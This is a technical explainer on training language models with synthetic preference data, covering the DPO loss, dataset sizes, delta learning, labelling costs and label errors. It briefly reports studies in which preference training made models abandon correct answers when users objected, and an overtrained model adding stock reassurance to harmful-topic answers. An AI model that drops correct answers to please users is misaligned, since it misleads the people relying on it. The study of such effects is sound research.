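# Aligning language models on large sets of synthetic preference data: risks, measurements and safeguards

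## What synthetic preference data is and how models are trained on it

Synthetic preference data is language model training data in which models, rather than people, wrote the responses, judged which of two was better, or did both. Developers use it late in training, once a model can follow instructions, to steer the model towards some kinds of answer and away from others. The datasets often contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far more than anyone will read.

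Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). For the prompt "Why does ice float on water?", one response might explain that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water, while the other attributes it to air bubbles trapped in the ice. The first would be labelled as chosen. The prompt, the responses and the label can each come from a person or a machine. A user might have typed the prompt into a chatbot, or a model might have generated it. The responses might be two samples from one model, or one sample each from a large model and a small one. The label might come from a human annotator, a model asked to compare the responses, or a fixed rule such as "the larger model's response wins", which can be applied without reading the responses.

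The generator is the model that writes the responses. A judge is a model that scores or compares responses, to label training data or to evaluate a trained model. The student is the model being trained. A reward model learns from preference pairs to give a numerical score to a single response. One model can fill several of these roles. Data is on-policy when the student generates the responses and off-policy when other models do.

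Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the student learns to imitate given responses. SFT needs only the good answer about ice, while preference training also needs the bad one.

### From a label to a loss

A label records which response won and nothing else. To train on it, developers need a formula that ties the outcome to numbers a model can adjust, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a score *r* and converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

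$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101. As Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability. Training a reward model minimises −log σ(r_c − r_r), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

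The older recipe has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to push the student towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their argument starts from the fact that the penalised problem has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the score, this gives

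$$r(y) = \beta\, s(y) + C_x$$

Here s(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y) is the shift in the log-probability of response *y* between the starting model and the solution. The last term, C_x, comes from the rescaling and would be very expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt *x*, so it is the same for both responses and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The student's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the scores. Putting them into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

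$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\bigr)$$

- π(y), which enters through the shift *s*, is now the probability that the student assigns to the whole response *y* after the prompt. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.
- π_ref is the same quantity from the reference model, a frozen copy of the student as it stood before preference training, normally straight after SFT.
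- s(y_c) measures how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of the chosen response since then, and s(y_r) does the same for the rejected response.
- β sets how firmly the reference holds the student in place. With a large β, a small shift in probabilities is enough to bring the loss down.

In a hypothetical example with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the correct answer about ice a log-probability of −60 and the air-bubble answer −55, so the wrong answer starts out more likely.

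| | Chosen | Rejected | β × (chosen shift − rejected shift) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −55 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Student A | −58 (up 2) | −58 (down 3) | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Student B | −66 (down 6) | −66 (down 11) | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.474 |

Student A has done what one would hope. Student B now gives the correct answer about 1/400 of the probability it did at the start, yet its loss is the same as Student A's because the wrong answer's probability fell further. Lambert describes this as one of DPO's core issues, noting that in practice both probabilities often fall and it is unclear which other responses gain the lost probability.

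So training responds only to differences between the two responses. If both open with the same sentence, that sentence contributes equally to both sides and cancels exactly. If both make the same mistake about density, the pair does little to correct it. The responses can differ in correctness, length, or formatting, such as bullet points versus plain paragraphs, and the loss has no term that identifies which difference the label was based on.

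The same property can be useful. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found in *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, that further SFT on a stronger model's responses made their own model worse. Training on such responses paired with weaker ones improved it.

Wrong labels have a disproportionate influence on training. The size of each update depends on a weight between 0 and 1, which is larger the more the student disagrees with the label. For student A the weight is 0.38. Swapping the label, so that the air-bubble answer counts as chosen, raises it to 0.62. The formula doesn't distinguish pairs the student has wrong from pairs the judge has wrong. Removing the weight doesn't solve the problem, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate.

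### Where the practice came from

The earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic preference data is from December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a model to refuse harmful requests without using human labels for harm. They collected 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, including 140,335 written by a model. Their assistant produced two responses to each prompt. A second model then received both responses as a multiple-choice question, with one of 16 written principles drawn at random, and the probabilities it gave to options (A) and (B) became the label. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

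*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) followed in October 2023 and brought the method to open models and general topics. Four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 is long out of date, but 32,778 of the prompts in the Olmo 3 preference set come from UltraFeedback.

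### What "200,000 samples" can mean

UltraFeedback also shows that a dataset's reported size can depend on what is counted. It has 63,967 prompts, 255,864 responses, 340,025 pairs and more than a million pieces of feedback. The pairs outnumber the responses because four responses to one prompt can form six pairs.

A dataset advertised as having "200,000 samples" is therefore ambiguous in size. If the samples are responses, with four per prompt, there are only 50,000 prompts. If they are pairs, with all six pairs formed from each prompt's four responses, there are about 33,000 prompts, and every response appears in three pairs. If each prompt has exactly one pair, there are 200,000 prompts and 400,000 responses. The last dataset covers six times as many prompts as the second and requires three times as many responses.

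| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, harmlessness part (2022) | 182,831 | 365,662 | 182,831 |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 63,967 | 255,864 | 340,025 |
| Olmo 3 Think preference set (2025) | 200,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| UltraMix (2025) | at most one per pair | at most two per pair | about 190,000 |
| SynPref-40M (2025) | at most one per pair | at most two per pair | about 40 million |

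It makes sense to measure training data in pairs because the loss is an average over pairs, but the number of pairs means little without the number of prompts.

For training a model with DPO, 200,000 pairs is now an ordinary size. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built UltraMix from five public datasets, and it is 30% smaller than the largest of them. Collections for training reward models can be much bigger. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources to make SynPref-40M, and kept 26 million after curation. Over 99% of the collection contains prompts or responses that a model wrote, so public preference data at this scale is almost entirely synthetic.

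### Why teams use it

The most obvious reason to use a model's preferences instead of human ones is cost. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the same textbook, estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs about $1, and sometimes more than $10, while a model's costs less than one cent. At those prices, labeling 200,000 pairs would cost between $200,000 and $2 million with humans, or less than $2,000 with a model.

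The second reason is speed. When a team changes its definition of a good response, it can rewrite the judge's instructions and relabel everything, whereas human annotators would have to start over. Bai and colleagues gave this as one of their motives. The third reason is coverage. The largest human-labelled set in Cui and colleagues' 2023 comparison had 118,263 pairs, and they complained that existing sets were either small or confined to a few tasks.

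Synthetic labels can help a model predict human preferences. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four sets of human comparisons. On average, it picked the response that people had preferred 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 60.1% for the best earlier open model with a full set of results. Adding three other public preference datasets raised the average to 71.0%, but nearly all of that gain came on the three tests that matched the added data. On the fourth, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The synthetic labels evidently carried a good deal of general information about human preferences, but a model that disagrees with people on a third of comparisons is a poor replacement for them. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

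### What size does and does not fix

A large enough dataset will average out random errors but not systematic ones.

Suppose a judge sees pairs in which one response is plainly better, and picks the wrong one at random 20% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels scores the better response higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A perfect judge's labels would have produced a larger gap, but the model still ranks the better response first. More data makes the estimate of the gap more precise, with the standard error on the 80% figure falling from 4 percentage points at 100 pairs to less than a tenth of a point at 200,000.

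Now suppose the two responses are equally good and the judge picks the longer one 70% of the time. The fitted model gives length a score of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, when the correct value is zero. Adding pairs reduces the uncertainty here too, but around the wrong value, so at 200,000 pairs the student has a very precise estimate of the judge's bias toward length.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as high-noise and low-bias, and synthetic preference data as low-noise and high-bias. Human annotators disagree with one another and are sometimes inconsistent, but much of that noise averages out. A single judge model applies the same biases to every pair. If the rule is right, synthetic data has more of the error that collecting more data cannot remove.

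There is some evidence of systematic label errors in large preference datasets. In an experiment on an early version of SynPref-40M, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to a reward model's training data and failed to beat the model they had started from. Curated pairs kept improving it. If the label errors were purely random, they should have mattered less and less over 12 million pairs. The result doesn't prove that the errors were systematic, because redundancy among the pairs may explain part of the plateau.

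Bai and colleagues saw an early case of a slight tendency becoming a habit. When they trained a model too long against their AI-labelled preferences, it began adding stock reassurance to its answers, telling people who had asked about racial superiority or terrorism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

Seven risks follow from building a dataset this way:

- Labels can be wrong: in four of the five datasets behind UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model, itself fallible, agreed with the given label in only 70 to 80% of pairs.
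- A spurious feature, meaning a property such as length or formatting that predicts the label without making the response better, can become what the student learns.
- Narrow data can bring on mode collapse, in which a model's outputs shrink to a few similar responses.
- Traits of the generator may reach the student through text in which no reader could find them.
- Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, inflates test scores, and teams look for it by matching n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens.
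- A model that trains on its own outputs over several rounds can amplify its own habits.
- Preference leakage, an inflated score that arises when the evaluating judge is related to the model that produced the training data, can make a flawed student look good.

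## Producing 200,000 pairs: prompts, responses and labels

To build a preference dataset, a team needs prompts, at least two responses to each, and a way of deciding which response is better. Prompts are usually the easy part. Ettinger and colleagues could draw on an SFT collection of more than two million when they built the preference sets for Olmo 3. The procedures in use differ in which models answer and in how the team picks the winner:

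- Many models answer each prompt, and a judge ranks the responses.
- A strong model and a weak model answer once each, and the strong model's response always counts as chosen.
- The student answers several times, and a reward model picks the pair.

### Many models answer and a judge ranks the responses

This procedure follows the one in UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues chose their pool of 17 models so that writing style would not indicate quality. If one family of models had written all the good responses, a student model could have learned that family's style instead of what made the responses good. They therefore included small and large models from the same family, such as LLaMA2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which write in a similar style but at different levels of quality. Each model also received a randomly drawn principle to follow, for example on honesty, to vary the responses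 further.

To keep GPT-4's scores consistent, Cui and colleagues had it score one aspect at a time, gave it a written description of what each score meant, showed it all four responses to a prompt in the same call, and made it explain its scores. They compared this with a simpler method, in which GPT-4 gave each response one overall score without seeing the others. A reward model trained on the simpler scores did about as well on three sets of human comparisons but was less accurate on the fourth (62.0% versus 65.2%). It's unclear whether this gap came from scoring by aspect or from scoring side by side, because the simpler method did neither.

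Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used the same procedure with newer models and about 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored four responses to each prompt. The response with the highest average score became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from those that scored lower. Some of the responses came from the student model. Other teams have since reused these pairs. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on models for Hebrew, describes a preference set of 260,000 examples that started from the Tülu 3 pairs. Half of the final set was translated into Hebrew.

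The main advantage of a judge is that it reads the responses, so the label can depend on what they say. The drawbacks are the cost of the calls, the judge's own biases, and the need for a pool of models that differ in quality. Ettinger and colleagues ran into the last problem when they updated the recipe for Olmo 3 with a better judge (GPT-4.1) and a newer pool. Their student averaged 55.4 across nine benchmarks, compared with 55.5 when trained on the previous Olmo generation's preference data. They suspect that the models in the new pool were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses barely differed. Two changes that made the rejected responses worse improved the student. Always including a weak model's response among those judged raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4.

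### Delta learning: why the gap between responses matters

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) had already offered an explanation. It proposes that the difference in quality between two responses (the delta) can be enough to improve a student model, even when neither response is as good as what the student already writes.

Let μ(x, y) be the utility of response *y* to prompt *x*. The hypothesis concerns natural pairs, with μ(x, y_c) > μ(x, y_r), in which the chosen response y_c is no better than the student's current level, so SFT on it hurts or at best does nothing. The hypothesis is that some such pairs exist for which preference training lifts the student above the level of y_c. How common they are remains open.

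In their cleanest experiment, "utility" is the number of bold section headers in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 5.9 headers per response before training.

| Training | Headers in chosen | Headers in rejected | Headers the student writes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

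Training the student to imitate responses with three headers reduced the number it wrote towards three. Training it to prefer three headers over two raised the number to 81, with nearly every word turned into a header. The student could learn from the pairs that more headers were better, but not how many were enough. This effect is useful when the responses differ in skill, but harmful when they differ in a quirk of formatting.

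Geng and colleagues then ran the same test on general quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so no chosen response could be better than what the 8B model already wrote. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could easily be noise, but reversing the labels moved the score the other way, as the hypothesis predicts.

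The full-scale test is more convincing. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and SFT model, but had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, with no judge. Training on these pairs raised the SFT model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored only 57.5. When the 1.5B model, which scored 45.8, wrote the chosen responses and a 0.5B model wrote the rejected ones, the average still rose to 59.3.

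In a further test, GPT-4o relabeled the best of these datasets. On 80.5% of pairs, it agreed with the rule that the bigger model wins. Training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, so they brought no overall benefit on these pairs.

A small mathematical model helps to explain how two poor teachers can improve a better student. In the version that Geng and colleagues analyse, the student is a vector θ₀ that classifies a point *x* as 1 or 0 according to the sign of ⟨θ₀, x⟩, and a vector θ* gives the right answers. One teacher, θ_c, supplies the chosen label y_c for each point, and a worse teacher, θ_r, supplies the rejected label y_r. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen label relative to the rejected one, and each pair moves the student in the direction (y_c − y_r)x. Points on which the teachers agree contribute nothing, because their labels cancel. Averaged over normally distributed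 data, the updates point along

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Write α for the cosine of the angle between a model and the truth θ*, so that a higher α means higher accuracy. The component of *v* in the direction of the truth is α_c − α_r. It is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however bad both are. The student improves if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle \theta_0^{\perp}, v^{\perp}\rangle > 0$$

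where θ₀ is scaled to length one and ⊥ marks the part of each vector at right angles to the truth. The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect. The second measures how far the teachers' errors push the student further into errors of its own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles to one another, so this term is usually small. If it is zero, teachers that are right 60% and 53% of the time (cosines of 0.3 and 0.1) can improve a student that is right 80% of the time (0.8), since κ = 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. Real language models learn from much the same text, though, and their errors may overlap far more than this.

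A difference in size between two models of the same family does not guarantee a useful delta. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and measured each delta with GPT-4o's scores on a scale of 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the delta grew to about 0.55 and then levelled off. Two datasets made the student worse, both with the 72B model's responses as chosen and those of a 32B or 14B model as rejected. During training on these two, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than the student's own, lowering the probability of either one makes the student unlearn good behaviour. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with two small generators. Training on a 7B search model's responses as chosen and those of a 3B model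 from the same family as rejected lowered a stronger student's score by 1.3 points on a test of multi-step questions.

### Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs

Ettinger and colleagues used delta learning for Olmo 3 Think, the version of their model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. A judged pool was less practical because few open models show their reasoning. *Dicta-LM 3.0* cites a similar shortage as the reason for focusing DPO on models that answer directly.

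For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one. The team filtered the chosen responses for unwanted topics and for statements about the model's identity. It left the rejected responses unfiltered because a mistake there might provide a useful contrast. Any content the filters catch can therefore remain only in the rejected responses, where the student learns to avoid it. The team also removed prompts that overlapped with its benchmarks. It chose the mix of prompts by running low-compute trials on responses without reasoning, then generating reasoning responses for the three best mixes and keeping the one that worked best.

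| Category | Prompts | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 65,314 | WildChat 40,701; Dolci Precise IF 19,365; Tülu 3 Persona IF 3,486; OpenAssistant 1,762 |
| Mathematics | 19,370 | Tülu 3 Persona MATH 10,657; Persona GSM 3,681; OpenMathInstruct 2 3,615; Persona Algebra 1,417 |
| Coding | 23,384 | Dolci Python Algorithms 13,236; Evol CodeAlpaca 7,634; Tülu 3 Persona Python 2,514 |
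| Safety | 11,881 | WildJailbreak 5,616; WildGuardMix 5,338; CoCoNot 927 |
| Science | 21,276 | OpenThoughts3 19,023; SciRiff 2,253 |
| Multilingual | 4,078 | Aya |
| Other | 20,830 | FLAN 19,660; TableGPT 1,170 |
| Sources not used in SFT | 33,867 | UltraFeedback 32,778; DaringAnteater 1,089 |
| Total | 200,000 | |

In the trials with different prompt mixes, adding code prompts unexpectedly lowered scores on code benchmarks. The student learns from the difference between the two responses to a prompt, and the prompt's topic doesn't determine that difference.

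Ettinger and colleagues then took a development version of the 7-billion-parameter student and compared continuing SFT on the chosen responses with running DPO on the pairs containing those responses. The averages below cover ten benchmarks.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, wrote the chosen responses | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
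| Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected responses | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Student before either | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Student after SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Student after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Imitation lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, and the largest drop was in following instructions. DPO's advantage remained after reinforcement learning, when a student that had been through DPO averaged 74.1 and one that had skipped it averaged 71.9, with a single run of each.

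This differs slightly from the situation in Geng and colleagues' hypothesis, because Qwen3 32B is a much better model than the student. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that imitation failed because the student had already trained on better responses during SFT.

When DPO makes a student worse, the cause may be the training setup rather than the pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes DPO on the 7B version of Olmo 3's set for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. At first, the training converged but left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe had caused no such drop in a conventional model. For the faster learning of earlier stages, the developers had tuned two mechanisms that spread work evenly across the network's parts. After they turned both off, DPO improved the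 quality of responses while preserving reasoning.

### Combining judged and unjudged pairs

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without visible reasoning, many suitable models were available, and Ettinger and colleagues used both procedures. The set has about 260,000 prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks it down into 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen3 models, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 picked from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The two versions of each conversation differ only in the last turn, so that it is clear which text the label refers to.

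| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH | BigBenchHard (reasoning) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student after SFT) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 |
| Judged pairs, worst response rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Strong-and-weak pairs | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 |
| Both | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 |

The strong-and-weak pairs improved mathematics more, while the judged pairs harmed instruction-following less. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are complementary. That looks right, but more than two-thirds of the combination's improvement over strong-and-weak pairs alone comes from one test, BigBenchHard. Without that test, the combination is ahead by about one point.

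Blank and colleagues found another reason not to rely on a single pair of generators. They measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 factual questions and 11 ways of objecting. For the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training on the strong-and-weak pairs alone raised it to 35%, while the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full set's increase. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses in the strong-and-weak pairs, gives up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the student's rate fell to 0.6%.

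They saw the same pattern with Tülu 3. Its original judged pairs slightly reduced the habit, whereas new responses to the same prompts from the two Qwen3 models more than doubled it. With a fixed pair of generators, every consistent difference between the two models correlates with the label, including differences in length and formatting. A varied pool of generators weakens that correlation but doesn't remove it, because the larger models tend both to produce the preferred response and to give way more.

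### What the student learns from the contrast

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what a student model learns about reasoning when the labels show only which response came from the bigger model. They trained the student, Nemotron-8B, on mathematics problems. A 3B model always wrote the rejected responses, while increasingly capable models wrote the chosen ones. A judge rated how well each step of the reasoning followed from the one before, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a five-point scale. As the gap grew, the student's mathematics scores hardly changed, but its science and coding scores kept improving. Geng and colleagues had found no further benefit beyond a gap of 0.55, but they measured general quality with a different judge, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

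Lee and colleagues also tested whether the contrast depends on correctness. They took a single 4B model's responses to the same 3,500 problems and built pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. The student scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training. Its score rose to 73.0% with pairs that favored a correct response over an incorrect one, and to 71.9% when both responses were incorrect. It improved even when the incorrect response was chosen over the correct one.

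They infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But a response with the wrong answer will often have worse reasoning too, so better reasoning is an odd explanation for a gain from training the model to prefer that response. Some of the improvement may come from DPO training on worked solutions, whether or not the preferred answers are correct. Correctness accounts for at most 1.1 points of the improvement, which is the gap between the best and worst combinations.

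Their most practical finding is that the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality did about as well as all 16,500. On hard mathematics problems, the full set gave 60% accuracy, and the smaller sets came within 0.65 points of that. But finding those pairs requires a judge, so selection reduces the work of training but not the work of producing the data.

The opposite case is a property on which the chosen and rejected responses agree. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studied models' positions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered 550 questions at many points during training, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT moved these positions a long way. One 3B model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally on immigration after SFT on real chatbot conversations.

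Subsequent DPO on UltraFeedback shifted no position by more than 13 points on the three topics for which Bhatia and colleagues give figures. The chosen and rejected responses in that dataset mostly express similar values and differ in tone or length, so there is little difference in values for DPO to learn from. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from preference training in general as minimal, but this understates the effect of SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model that they also tested. SimPO made support for climate action 27 points more likely.

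To test the effect of a clear difference in values, they had a model write a supportive and an opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive response was the chosen one, DPO raised the probability of support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and reinforcement learning with a reward model had no effect. When the opposed response was the chosen one, DPO moved the student only part of the way toward opposition, because SFT had made that position unlikely. General-purpose preference data is therefore unlikely to correct unwanted values that a student acquired in SFT. A team that wants to change those values needs pairs that differ on them, or different SFT data.

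### The student answers and a reward model picks the pair

Here the data is on-policy. The student answers each prompt several times, with some randomness so that the responses differ. A reward model scores every response, and the team pairs a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, describes a set of over 100,000 pairs built partly along these lines. For writing tasks, the developers scored sampled responses with their own reward model and assembled them into pairs. For safety, they tried pairing the student's ordinary response with either a refusal written by a person or one the student wrote because of an instruction in the system prompt. They adopted the second method. A likely advantage is that both responses are in the student's own style, so they differ mainly in whether the student refuses.

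The same is true of on-policy pairs in general. Both responses come from the student, so differences between authors can't reveal the label, and training acts on responses the student produces itself. But it is hard to get enough contrast between responses from one model.

If the scores for one prompt follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and worst response is 1.13 standard deviations with two samples, 2.06 with four, 2.85 with eight and 3.53 with sixteen. Going from eight samples to sixteen doubles the number of responses to generate and score, but widens the gap by only about a quarter. Part of the gap is error, because picking the extremes favours responses that the reward model has misjudged. If its mistakes account for half of the variation in scores, they also account for half of the expected gap. If the student gets a problem wrong every time, the chosen response will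 be wrong too, although Lee and colleagues' results suggest that such a pair can still be of some use.

### Counting generations and judge calls

The table gives the number of responses and scoring calls for 200,000 pairs before any filtering, with one pair per prompt unless otherwise noted.

| Procedure | Responses to generate | Judge or reward model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Four models and a judge, one call per aspect | 800,000 | 800,000 |
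| Four models and a judge, one call for everything | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Four models and a judge, one call per aspect, all six pairs per prompt | about 133,000 | about 133,000 |
| Strong model against weak model | 400,000 | 0 |
| Half judged (one call per aspect), half strong against weak | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Student answers eight times, reward model scores each response | 1,600,000 | 1,600,000 |

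Using all six pairs from each prompt takes fewer calls only because it covers a sixth as many prompts. UltraFeedback also includes a written critique of every response, which would add 800,000 calls to the first row.

The call counts are only a rough guide to the computation needed, because calls vary in size. In the strong-and-weak procedure, half of the responses take little computation, because a 0.6B model needs about 2% of the computation of a 32B model to write a response of the same length. With the smaller generators that Geng and colleagues used, producing the responses took about 6% of the computation of the Tülu 3 recipe. A reward model reads a response once and returns a number, whereas a judge in the style of UltraFeedback reads four responses and writes an explanation. At UltraFeedback's average lengths, a judge making 800,000 calls would read about 1.1 billion tokens, not counting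 the instructions.

The figures are much larger for reasoning models. Olmo 3's reasoning responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. At 10,000 tokens each, a judge that reads four responses per call would read 32 billion tokens over 800,000 calls, which makes a rule that needs no judge much more attractive.

Judging ordinary responses costs relatively little. Geng and colleagues put the cost of the GPT-4o labels for Tülu 3 at about $10,000, or roughly $7,400 per 200,000 prompts. At Lambert's 2026 prices, labelling 200,000 prompts would cost less than $2,000. Ettinger and colleagues value the computing time for their 32B reasoning model at $2.75 million, and $7,400 is less than 0.3% of that. A developer with that budget can easily afford to have a judge read every pair, but a team adapting a small open model may prefer to pay for judging only a sample.

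## Checking whether the chosen response is really better

Some labels will be wrong whether a judge reads every pair or a rule assigns the labels without reading any. Before training on 200,000 pairs, a team needs to know how many labels favor the worse response and whether the mistakes have anything in common.

### How labels go wrong

The simplest fault is that the judge prefers the worse response. A judge can miss a bug in a program, accept an invented citation, or choose a polished answer over a correct one.

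Often the two responses in a pair are also similar in quality. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of six reward models on a set of human preferences, and read 100 of the pairs on which they disagreed. In most of these pairs, the two responses were about equally good. When both suggested something harmful, GPT-4o still had to pick one, and its choice was close to random. Djuhera and colleagues note a similar problem in UltraFeedback, which sometimes gives both responses in a pair the same score, so the choice of winner is arbitrary.

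Judges can also favour whichever response they see first. Suppose a judge picks the first response regardless of content on 20% of pairs. If the team shuffles the order, half of those picks will be wrong, adding random errors to 10% of the labels. If the team always puts the larger model's response first, the larger model will win all of those pairs. Yeh and Li shuffled the order when they used models as labellers, as did Liu and colleagues. A stronger precaution is to have the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, which doubles the number of calls. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair is probably close to a tie.

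Finally, the code that turns scores into labels can fail even when the judge is right. UltraFeedback gives each response ratings for separate qualities and an overall score, which accompanies GPT-4's written critique. The data-annotation company Argilla sorted the chosen responses by overall score, read some of the highest, and noticed a "strong mismatch" between score and quality. GPT-4's critiques of these responses were highly negative. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a bug report on GitHub, explains that responses with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high one, such as 10. By then the scores had already been used in the training data for Zephyr, a widely used open chat model. Argilla trained a better model by using a different score to select the chosen responses.

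This kind of fault does more damage than an ordinary misjudgement because it marks some of the worst responses in the dataset as the best. It would also have been easy to find by sorting the responses by score and reading a few dozen at each end alongside the judge's explanations.

### Random flips and errors in one direction

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can have very different effects on a student. Suppose that a correctly labelled pair pushes the student in the right direction by an average amount *g*. If a share *e* of the labels flip at random, the average push becomes

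$$(1-e)\,g + e\,(-g) = (1-2e)\,g$$

An error rate of 25% therefore halves the signal, and a rate of 50% removes it. The variation between pairs doesn't shrink with it, so at an error rate of e the team needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs for the same precision. At 25%, 200,000 pairs are roughly as informative as 50,000 correctly labelled ones.

In DPO, the factor of 1 − 2e is exact at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5. After that, wrong labels gain weight as the student learns to favor the better response. If *w* is the weight a pair would have with the correct label, the average push is proportional to w − e. Student A in the earlier example had a weight of 0.38, so random flips at 25% would leave 0.13, or about a third of the push from correct labels. At this flip rate, the push reaches zero once the student gives the better response a 75% chance of winning.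 Random flips make the student less confident, but they don't make it prefer the worse response.

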